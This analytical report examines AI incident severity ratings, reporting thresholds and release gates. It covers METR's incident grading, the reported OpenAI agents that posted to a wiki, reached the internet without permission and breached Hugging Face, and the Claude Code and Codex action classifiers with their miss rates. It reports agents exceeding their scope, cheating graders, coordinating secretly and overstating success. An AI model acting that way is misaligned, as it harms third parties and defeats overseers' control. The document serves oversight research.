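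Potential severity may be even harder to rate consistently. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 AI incidents involving children. On a random sample of 150, its researchers' agreement was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for worst-case flags.

### Grading behaviour instead of damage

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, grades incidents regardless of the damage they caused. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which an AI agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and scores each one for overreach and deception. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception as what it did to avoid detection or hide the evidence.

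Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight someone would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the task. Higher tiers cover agents that got around routine security or monitoring, and the top tier covers agents that resisted an active investigation or a shutdown attempt. A language model then ranks the incidents within each tier by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing or to discover it reliably.

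These grades can differ sharply from ratings of harm. An agent that wipes a company's database because it misread an instruction may do a lot of damage, but it has not knowingly overreached. An agent that escapes its test environment and hides the evidence may score high on both scales even if it does no damage. METR's approach resembles the aviation schemes based on which barriers remained, and it suits someone deciding how closely to monitor an agent.

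Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase logs.

The collection cannot show how common such behaviour is. Eighteen of the incidents came from METR's own tests. Staff picked them as the most interesting after a quick review of cases that included more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports. Counting incidents by developer would therefore mostly measure which developers publish the details, just as high reporting rates in English hospitals were partly due to staff feeling free to report. METR says companies may also have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

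### The missing denominator

AI incident databases fill in very little of the table needed to check whether a rating predicts harm:

| | Harm followed | No harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Rated high before the outcome** | Partly filled: reported incidents, but with ratings from afterwards | Empty, except for a few near misses and hazards |
| **Rated low before the outcome** | Partly filled: reported incidents, but with ratings from afterwards | Empty: nobody records ordinary, uneventful use |

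The left-hand column alone could give at most the sensitivity, and only for reported incidents that someone had rated again without knowing how they ended. The MIT tool does the opposite by passing on only a list of harms, which makes the rating a cleaner measure of the outcome but removes most of what someone could have known beforehand.

The number of incidents is no substitute. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that it mixes three things, which can be written roughly as:

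$$\text{reported incidents} = \text{uses} \times \text{harm per use} \times \text{share reported}$$

If people use a system four times as much and each use becomes half as likely to cause an incident, the number of incidents doubles although the system has become safer.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had two matching entries for 2024, each covering one case, and 12 for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individual people, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Most of the apparent increase therefore comes from a change in the kind of document added to the database. The harm may well have grown too, but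 we can't tell from these counts by how much.

One partial remedy is to divide the number of incidents by the number of AI-related events in the news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) reports that the OECD monitor is finding more incidents, but that they remain a stable share of those events. This corrects for growing media interest in AI but not for growing use of it. Mengesha and colleagues say that news coverage also favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English.

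An absence of incidents is just as hard to interpret. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) searched news accounts of 286 incidents for 171 workplace tasks and found no incidents involving 78 of the tasks. AI may be safe for those tasks, few people may use it for them, or the failures may not have made the news.

Companies hold far more cases than the public collections do. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites an Axios report that leading AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents, and that most of these were not known to have caused harm outside the company. Those records could fill part of the right-hand column, but outsiders cannot use them.

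In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used language models to check about 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents, including those in which nothing went wrong, which made it possible to calculate how often problems occurred. Agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection, or about 86, and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, or about 4. An incident database might contain a few examples from either group, but it would not show that the behaviour was many times more common in the public sessions. The study does not test the use of severity ratings to gate decisions, because the models judged each session after it had ended, and "severe" could mean either blatant misconduct or serious consequences.

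Some harms are missing from the table because they do not occur as incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative gives the example of workers losing jobs to AI, which builds up over many separate decisions. Only 24 of the 1,498 incidents in the June 2026 data fall under socioeconomic and environmental harm. That domain includes competitive pressure among developers, which Saeri and colleagues' experts rated as one of the most severe risks. The experts could be wrong, but a shortage of news stories about single events is not evidence that they are.

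### Turning ratings into a ranking of risks

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) is one of two related papers on using severity ratings to decide which AI harms need attention first. It proposes a score called AIH and tests it on human-annotated incidents from AIAAIC. Political and physical harms scored highest, and the paper concludes that they warrant urgent action.

The score starts with the share of incidents at or below each severity level. It plots those shares against the rank of the level and takes the area under the curve. Giudici and colleagues applied it to the MIT ratings, which run from 0 to 5 in the exported data. With six levels, the area works out to:

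$$\text{AIH} = \frac{\text{average rating} + 0.5}{6}$$

AIH is therefore the average severity rating of the reported incidents, expressed on a different scale. Averaging ranks treats every step between levels as equal, although Vei and colleagues present AIH as a way to avoid assuming exact distances between them. Moving one incident from 1 to 5 raises the score as much as moving four incidents from 1 to 2, even if the first change represents a million deaths and the second a few broken arms.

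Giudici and colleagues' main proposal is a set of indices based on Lorenz zonoids, a many-dimensional version of the curve that economists use to measure inequality of income. The tracker gives each incident separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. For each category of harm, the researchers count the incidents at each of the five positive levels under each of these three headings. One of their two main indices is:

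$$R_D = \frac{1}{2dn^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{d}\frac{(a_{is}-a_{js})^2}{\bar{a}_s^2}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of levels (5), $d$ is the number of headings (3), $a_{is}$ is the number of incidents at level $i$ under heading $s$, and $\bar{a}_s$ is the average number of incidents per level under heading $s$. The index is high when incidents are concentrated at a few levels and zero when they are spread evenly across all five.

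The index is the same whichever level the ratings bunch at. If every incident were rated 1 under all three headings, that level would hold five times the average and the others would hold nothing, so the index would be 8 × 5√3 / 150, or about 0.462. It would be the same if every incident were rated 5.

In practice the incidents bunch at 1, so the index is highest for the types of harm with the lowest ratings:

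| Type of harm | Average direct rating, worked out from AIH | $R_D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 1.00 | 0.461 |
| Physical | 1.14 | 0.438 |
| Financial | 1.34 | 0.391 |
| Malicious content | 1.65 | 0.359 |

Environmental harm ranks first because almost no incident in the data involved it. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity, frequency or importance, but still suggest that the top categories may deserve closer examination. A regulator who followed that suggestion would start with the kinds of harm for which the database has the least information.

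AIH is the average rating of past incidents, and $R_D$ measures how unevenly those ratings are distributed. Neither estimates the chance that a future use of AI will cause harm. Both papers distinguish past harm from the risk of future harm and say that managing AI requires information about each.

### What incident records can do

The databases are much better at showing that a kind of failure exists. One well-documented case is enough, however many uses pass without incident. Laboratory tests cannot always show this. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected public reports of AI systems covertly pursuing goals of their own, partly because behaviour seen in tests may not occur in real use. Conversely, the incidents involving children reveal harms that standard safety tests miss.

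People also report failures that automatic monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They note that AI has no widely adopted system for reporting near misses. Such reports would add cases that ended harmlessly.

Past incidents can also supply test cases for a gate. A company whose agent deleted a database could reconstruct what the agent was about to do, remove any mention of the result, and check whether the gate would have stopped it. If the gate would have allowed the deletion, the company has found a flaw and does not need a base rate to know that it matters. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a gate that blocked everything would also pass. Some developers already write block rules from logs of their own incidents.

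METR's most useful finding is that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught all 44 incidents in its collection. A company can act on this without knowing how often agents misbehave, but the finding doesn't cover incidents that nobody noticed.

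## Severity thresholds in AI release and incident-reporting rules

Lawmakers and AI companies have begun to use severity levels in rules about what developers must report and which models they may release. Some of the levels describe disasters that no frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) is known to have caused, so nobody can compare those levels with past outcomes the way security researchers compared CVSS scores.

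### What each threshold controls

California's *SB 53*, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days to do so, according to Mission Local. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the law has four categories of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. The thresholds for those three range from bodily injury to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm, but the model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that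 behaviour, and in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition.

California's SB 53 sets no severity level above which a developer must withhold a model. It holds large developers to the safety plans they publish, so the release gate is whatever the company wrote in its plan. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3 Codex in violation of its own plan. The watchdog's founder said the law requires little, because a company can choose and change its own plan as long as it follows the plan and describes it honestly.

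Under the EU's AI Act, an event can count as a "serious incident" if it causes a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena expected enforcement of the Act to begin soon. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines that start when a company learns of an incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* lists deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm. Reports go to regulators, not the public. The code's safety chapter has applied since August 2025.

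OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the document in which the company explains how it meets both the Californian and the European rules:

| Rule | Threshold | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage; or deception of the developer | A report |
| EU AI Act | A death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | A report |
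| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach or serious harm | A report, with a deadline |
| OpenAI's framework | A risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Release |
| OpenAI's incident response plan | Severity levels that the framework does not list | The company's response |

California and OpenAI use almost the same figures, but OpenAI applies them to harm that a model might cause and California applies them to harm that has already happened. California's threshold is therefore much harder to reach, even though a needless report burdens a developer far less than a needless product delay. If the burden of a false alarm determined each threshold, the threshold for reporting would be the lowest.

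### Gating a release on a harm that has never happened

OpenAI's framework turns a hypothetical disaster into a decision about a particular model in several steps:

1. It names the harm to prevent, which includes any single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion.
2. Staff work out how a model could contribute to that harm through cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation of the public, or loss of human control.
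3. For most of these areas, the framework describes three tiers of capability. A model in the top cyber tier could, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal.
4. Before release, staff run tests that approximate the capabilities in each tier, with scores set in advance that suggest a model has reached the next one.
5. Staff weigh the scores with other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model, and judge whether the safeguards bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.
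6. If they do not, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards.

Only the first step concerns severity. The others are a way of estimating likelihood, and the tests in step 4 inform only part of that estimate. A rough breakdown is:

$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{capable}) \times P(\text{attempt} \mid \text{capable}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail} \mid \text{attempt})$$

Suppose that after testing there is still a 10% chance that a model could help cause such a disaster. If it can, there is a 50% chance that someone will try, and a 2% chance that the attempt will get past the safeguards and succeed. The overall risk is then 1 in 1,000. If the 2% should have been 20%, the true risk is 1 in 100, and no capability test would have revealed the error.

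A record without disasters is weak evidence that a release policy is safe. If developers had released 30 comparable models without a disaster, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk per release would still be about 10%. A regulator could not use that record to tell an acceptable policy from one that would lead to a disaster every ten or fifteen releases.

Under the framework, OpenAI handles some of this uncertainty cautiously. It treats the result of a one-time capability test as a lower bound, because better prompting or tools may bring out more ability later. It also says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new tier. These positions are compatible only if the model scores well below the threshold, because a lower bound just under the threshold doesn't rule out the higher tier. When OpenAI could not rule out a higher tier, it has sometimes treated the model as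 having reached it. This approach will produce false alarms, but accepting them makes sense if they result in extra safeguards and the alternative is a mass-casualty attack.

The gate's scope is a larger problem, because a model can do harm before anyone has decided whether to deploy it. The framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but covers internal use only where a model might circumvent oversight. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which is older but still in use, also commits the company not to deploy very capable models until it has built sufficient safeguards.

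### Tests as forecasts of behaviour after release

A direct check of these forecasts would compare how often a model misbehaves in tests before release with how often it misbehaves with real users afterward. The closest published evidence is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which describes how a group of its models broke into another company's systems in July during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym.

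Afterwards OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, so a forecast based on the model without them could be wrong by a similar factor. Both rates come from tests, so they show how much the setting matters but not which rate matches real use. The higher rate is relevant to anyone who runs the model without ChatGPT's protections, including OpenAI's own researchers.

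ExploitGym also had problems as a measure of capability. It was meant to test whether a model could find and use a software flaw, but many agents looked for the answers instead. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check whether agents had used the intended solution, so they could get credit for answers they got by cheating. Breaking into a real company did not raise an agent's score, though it was much stronger evidence of dangerous ability than solving an exercise.

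The agents also reasoned about how the test would score them, which OpenAI calls metagaming. Some already had the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they wrongly believed the grader would want more. A model that knows it is being tested may behave differently when it thinks it is not, and the result would then show only how it behaves during tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* expects this problem to get worse. In its lowest tier for loss of control, a model can recognise a test if prompted and may underperform if told to. In the middle tier, a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, so it could hide the evidence needed to place it in that tier.

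Developers can give a model fewer clues that it is being tested by building tests from real users' requests instead of invented scenarios. Comparing the rate of misbehaviour in those tests with the rate after release would then measure calibration directly. This works better for common faults, such as false claims of success, than for catastrophic ones, because a sample of 100,000 ordinary conversations may contain hundreds of false claims but no attempts to build a weapon.

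### A stress test with ten incidents

Escalation rules, which decide when an incident needs wider attention, are easier to try out because incidents already exist. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a set of rules for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The rules have eight criteria:

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
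| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with weapons of mass destruction, did someone steal a model, or did its developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? |
| 5. Harm | What type of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 out of 5? |
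| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere? |

An incident goes straight to escalation if it meets criterion 3, whatever harm it has caused, or if it reaches level 4 and spreads across borders. Less serious cases with signs of a wider risk receive an alert, and the rest are discarded. Gomez and colleagues applied these questions to ten incidents, noting what evidence was available at different times, and then changed some of the facts to see when the result would change.

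| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
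| A military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

A case can be a "discard" even if the harm was serious. The military case was out of scope, and the school shooting did not meet the causation requirement because AI was a possible way to detect the danger, not a cause of it.

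The severity scale failed in two cases. Regulators treated the Grok images and the psychological harm to chatbot users as severe, but neither reached level 4 in any category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale had no way to combine those scores. Its descriptions were also a poor fit for distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity.

Gomez and colleagues nevertheless report that both cases passed the level 4 test once they assessed many small harms together, as criterion 4 allows. This is hard to reconcile with the scores of 3. The escalations seem to be based more on the researchers' view of the total harm than on the scale's written definitions. Another team that applied those definitions strictly might have escalated neither case.

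They trace missed incidents to four features of current rules.

A developer may see a model help someone work on a weapon, or discover that its model has been stolen, without ever learning what happened next. If it has to report only when harm results, it may never know that it has a duty to report. Gomez and colleagues would drop the requirement that harm has occurred where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the result. Public health already has a rule like this, which requires countries to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

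Judging incidents one at a time can miss their combined harm. Grok users produced about 6,700 of the images an hour at the peak. Each image might rate 2 or 3, so a rule that assesses them separately would escalate none. EU rules avoid this by requiring banks and other financial firms to assess together any computer failures that share a root cause.

Before a company can report a breach of fundamental rights, it has to work out which of many laws apply and what a breach would look like in its data. SB 53's thresholds are much clearer, but they miss many harms. A hack that caused documented psychological harm to some of its 10,000 victims could fall below both the 50-casualty and the $1 billion damage thresholds. The financial rules use several moderate thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, or a loss above €100,000.

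OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Because this harm is continuous, a rule that required escalation whenever it was present would trigger every week. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which escalate fraud when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.10%, a developer would escalate only after roughly 200,000 more users had shown these risk factors. However, this rule would treat the first 500,000 as normal, and developers currently choose their own definitions of what to count.

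These explanations are plausible, but ten incidents cannot show how well the criteria work. The researchers picked the cases by hand, already knew the outcomes, and acknowledge that other assessors might judge them differently. None of the ten was an ordinary, harmless event, so the false-positive rate is unknown. That gap matters most for criterion 3, which applies regardless of the amount of harm. If leading companies had 20,000 agent incidents to investigate and 2% counted as a loss of control, 400 cases would go to international bodies under this criterion, and most of those cases might have done no damage outside the company.

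### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face breach

Three months after the cut-off for that stress test, a real case tested several of these thresholds at once. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence of events inside the company. The dates for a related episode, in which OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board, come from *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's account that is highly critical of the company.

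| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in training began leaving each other messages on an internal service | Nobody, as far as is known |
| 24 May | Agents on ordinary web-search tasks first wrote to the wiki | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Late May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
| 16–22 June | Posts on the wiki peaked, then stopped after visits from OpenAI's network addresses | The wiki's administrator and, apparently, someone at OpenAI |
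| 27 June | An alarm led responders to a cybersecurity test, which they let continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken over the internal service | OpenAI's security team |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach by an unidentified attacker | The public |
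| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents, then said so publicly | OpenAI, then the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, without the wiki episode | |
| 4 September | Outside researchers published the wiki posts | The public |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to the agents.

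The decision on 27 June to let a cybersecurity test continue was a severity judgement used as a gate. On-call staff knew that agents in the test were exchanging messages and probing the internal network, and advised that nobody needed to stop the test. The break-in began two weeks later, and OpenAI now says that, in hindsight, some early signals should have prompted a faster response.

Hindsight may make that alarm seem a stronger warning than it was. OpenAI has not published how often similar alarms were followed by no harm, so outsiders cannot tell what share of them led to harm. But the staff could have had good reason to pause the test even if they thought a break-in very unlikely. If pausing cost $10,000 and would prevent a break-in costing $10 million, it would be worthwhile at any probability of a break-in above 1 in 1,000. These figures are invented, but a break-in would probably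 have cost far more than a pause.

The raters also lacked facts that others in the company had. The team that saw unauthorised internet access in late May knew about the most worrying behaviour, but its significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July. They could see only a compromised service, which they repaired. A better severity scale would not have helped them rate evidence they had not received.

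One of the researchers who found the wiki posts doubted that the Hugging Face breach would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed them. Nobody can test that claim, but the posts showed weeks before the breach that agents with harmless tasks would coordinate through unapproved channels. OpenAI already had similar evidence from its internal service.

### Which thresholds the incidents met

| Threshold | Hugging Face breach | Wiki posts |
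|---|---|---|
| SB 53, categories that require harm | Not met | Not met |
| SB 53, deception of the developer | Disputed | Unclear |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | Plausibly met | Poor fit |
| OpenAI's "critical" level of cyber ability | Disputed | Not relevant |

According to Mission Local, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the deception category could still apply, and Arnold and Llerena find each of its conditions open to argument. The agents did get around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have been using every available means to finish a task, without trying to hide what they did. The breach happened during an evaluation, but the evaluation was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest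 condition to meet is a material increase in catastrophic risk, because a limited theft of data is far less serious than 50 deaths.

The OECD classified the same breach differently. Its incident monitor entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), counts the breach as actual harm because it disrupted critical infrastructure, but gives it the lowest of the monitor's three levels for actual harm.

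OpenAI's own capability threshold was no easier to apply. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought that, on a plain reading, the models had met the company's "critical" standard for cyber ability, because they had worked without human help and combined several unknown flaws. But the standard also refers to attacks "of all severity levels", which leaves room to argue that one episode is not enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this. A release gate would not have stopped most of the activity anyway, because it came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

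The gate did affect another model, Astra, which OpenAI was preparing for release. In August OpenAI said Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyber ability, and the company paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). This is how a capability threshold is supposed to work, since the company acted before Astra caused a comparable breach. It does not show that the threshold was in the right place, because nobody knows what Astra would have done without the pause.

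The wiki posts initially went unreported for a different reason. Agents had written about 18,000 of them to an inactive site, with little measurable damage. OpenAI said it had handled the posts as an example of misalignment, or behaviour that departs from what developers intended, and not as a security incident like the Hugging Face breach. It chose that category before any rating of severity, and the choice largely determined who heard about the posts. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about them for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. According to Reuters, OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September and said that such incidents needed more transparency.

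### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promises in its technical report to set severity-based triggers for escalating behaviour such as attempts to cross boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting around another company's security. Each severity level will have its own response. Separate thresholds during training will determine whether staff contain a model immediately, correct the problem while training continues, or fix it before the next run. These behaviours need not cause harm to qualify, so an agent's unauthorised message to another agent could now trigger escalation, whereas the wiki posts did not.

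One new rule already specifies that when an automated monitor raises an alert of the highest severity, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The test on 27 June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, a similar test that triggered a highest-severity alert would stop unless someone could show that it was safe to continue.

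OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which was not running on the tests involved, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence of future performance, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, so they should do well on this case. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, which will largely determine whether staff keep following the 30-minute rule after repeated needless pauses.

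On 16 September OpenAI added a framework for telling the public about misalignment. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then put it on one of three tracks, as Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, usually for complex cases that involve other organisations | No fixed target |

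A case's track depends on how much work it needs, not on how severe it was. OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when a case's significance is uncertain. Employees who think the company should publish a case can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them. The first six reports included two cases that few harm scales would have rated above their lowest level: a model that invented missing data, and agents that uploaded a workbook to public websites despite instructions to use only local files.

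If the framework had existed and someone had flagged the unauthorised internet access on 26 May, the 12-day track would have led to publication by about 11 June, a month before the breach. But agents had already used other organisations' services by then, so the case might have gone on the track with no deadline. The framework is also voluntary, and OpenAI decides what qualifies.

Outside organisations are still finding cases. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that agents it believes were OpenAI's had made unapproved edits to its wikis and had tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool. It found no sign that they had compromised its systems, but said their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026).

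### High thresholds or earlier triggers

The best argument for high thresholds based on harm is that people can usually agree on whether an incident meets them. Courts and companies know how to count deaths and estimate damage, but lawyers could argue for months over whether an agent "deceived" its developer. A high threshold also keeps trivial reports from burying important ones, which could happen if companies had to file a report every time an agent exceeded its instructions. And if companies must report whatever a risk assessment finds, they have a reason to assess less thoroughly.

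But the government hardly needs a company's report to learn of an incident that has killed more than 50 people. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting is useful mainly because it reveals what only the developer knows, and that the deception category defeats this purpose because officials often cannot judge whether a model deceived anyone, or whether catastrophic risk has increased, until they have the details a report would contain. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, or reveal a failure of security. Since the breach, OpenAI has asked California for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

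"Unexpected" is as open to dispute as "deceptive", though, and a company that wanted to avoid a report could say it had expected the behaviour. A short list of events, like criterion 3 in Gomez and colleagues' rules, would be easier to enforce. The theft of a model, for example, would count whether or not anyone had used the stolen model. "Loss of control" is less clear, and a legislature that listed it would have to say whether it includes an agent posting to an abandoned wiki.

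Arnold and Llerena propose managing the volume of reports by making most of them easy to file. A company could send a brief notice at first and the details once it had contained the incident, or combine less urgent cases in a periodic, anonymised report. Lawmakers could then reserve the high thresholds for more demanding duties. Under this system, the Hugging Face breach would have required at least a notice, and the wiki posts might have been one line in a quarterly summary. Regulators would also begin to receive reports of incidents that ended without harm.

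## Automatic approval of a coding agent's actions

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by running commands on someone's computer. One bad command can destroy data before anyone files an incident report, so a gate must judge each command before it runs to prevent this harm. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve commands one at a time. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of the requests, and over time many stopped paying close attention. In March 2026, Anthropic described an alternative called auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, approves or blocks commands. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans on 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

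### From an incident log to a block rule

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehavior, and it adapted examples from the log to show what auto mode should block. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

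Before the command runs, it is clear that it would destroy something, that this would be hard to undo, and that the request was too vague to cover it. Auto mode can therefore block the command without checking whether colleagues still have copies of the work it would delete.

The default settings contain more than twenty block rules. They cover actions that destroy data or send it outside the user's environment, weaken security, rely on code or services that the agent has no reason to trust, or affect other people's work. Anthropic describes the process in roughly these steps:

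1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later.
2. For most other actions, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking.
3. If the quick filter flags an action, the classifier looks at it again and reasons step by step before deciding.
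4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might make a bad command sound reasonable.

Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch agents that take too much initiative or misunderstand what a command will affect, because it had real examples of both but none of an agent pursuing a goal of its own. The block rules still apply to such an agent, but the incident log provides little evidence of how well they would work.

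### The March results

Anthropic tested the quick filter alone and then both stages together:

| Test | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets a larger share of dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real sessions in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised.

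A miss rate of 17% on the 52 real cases means about nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The interval for the synthetic cases is narrower, about 4% to 7%, but they cover only one kind of danger. The real cases may also be unusually easy to recognise, because they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore contains no dangerous actions that everybody overlooked.

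How many of the blocked actions are really dangerous depends on the base rate, which Anthropic does not give. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a sensitivity of 83%, two plausible base rates lead to these results:

| | 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous | 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Total actions | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 83 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 17 | 17 |
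| Harmless actions blocked | About 400 | About 4,000 |
| Positive predictive value | 17% | 2% |

The likelihood ratio is high, at about 208, but at either base rate most blocked actions would still be harmless. With only 52 cases, the miss rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. That range hardly affects the positive predictive value, which stays between 15% and 18% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. It matters much more for the damage that gets through, since the gate would miss over three times as many dangerous actions at 30% as at 9%.

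A similar gate at OpenAI gives a rough idea of the base rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate AI reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area that limits the damage it can do, and the reviewer checks actions that would reach outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven.

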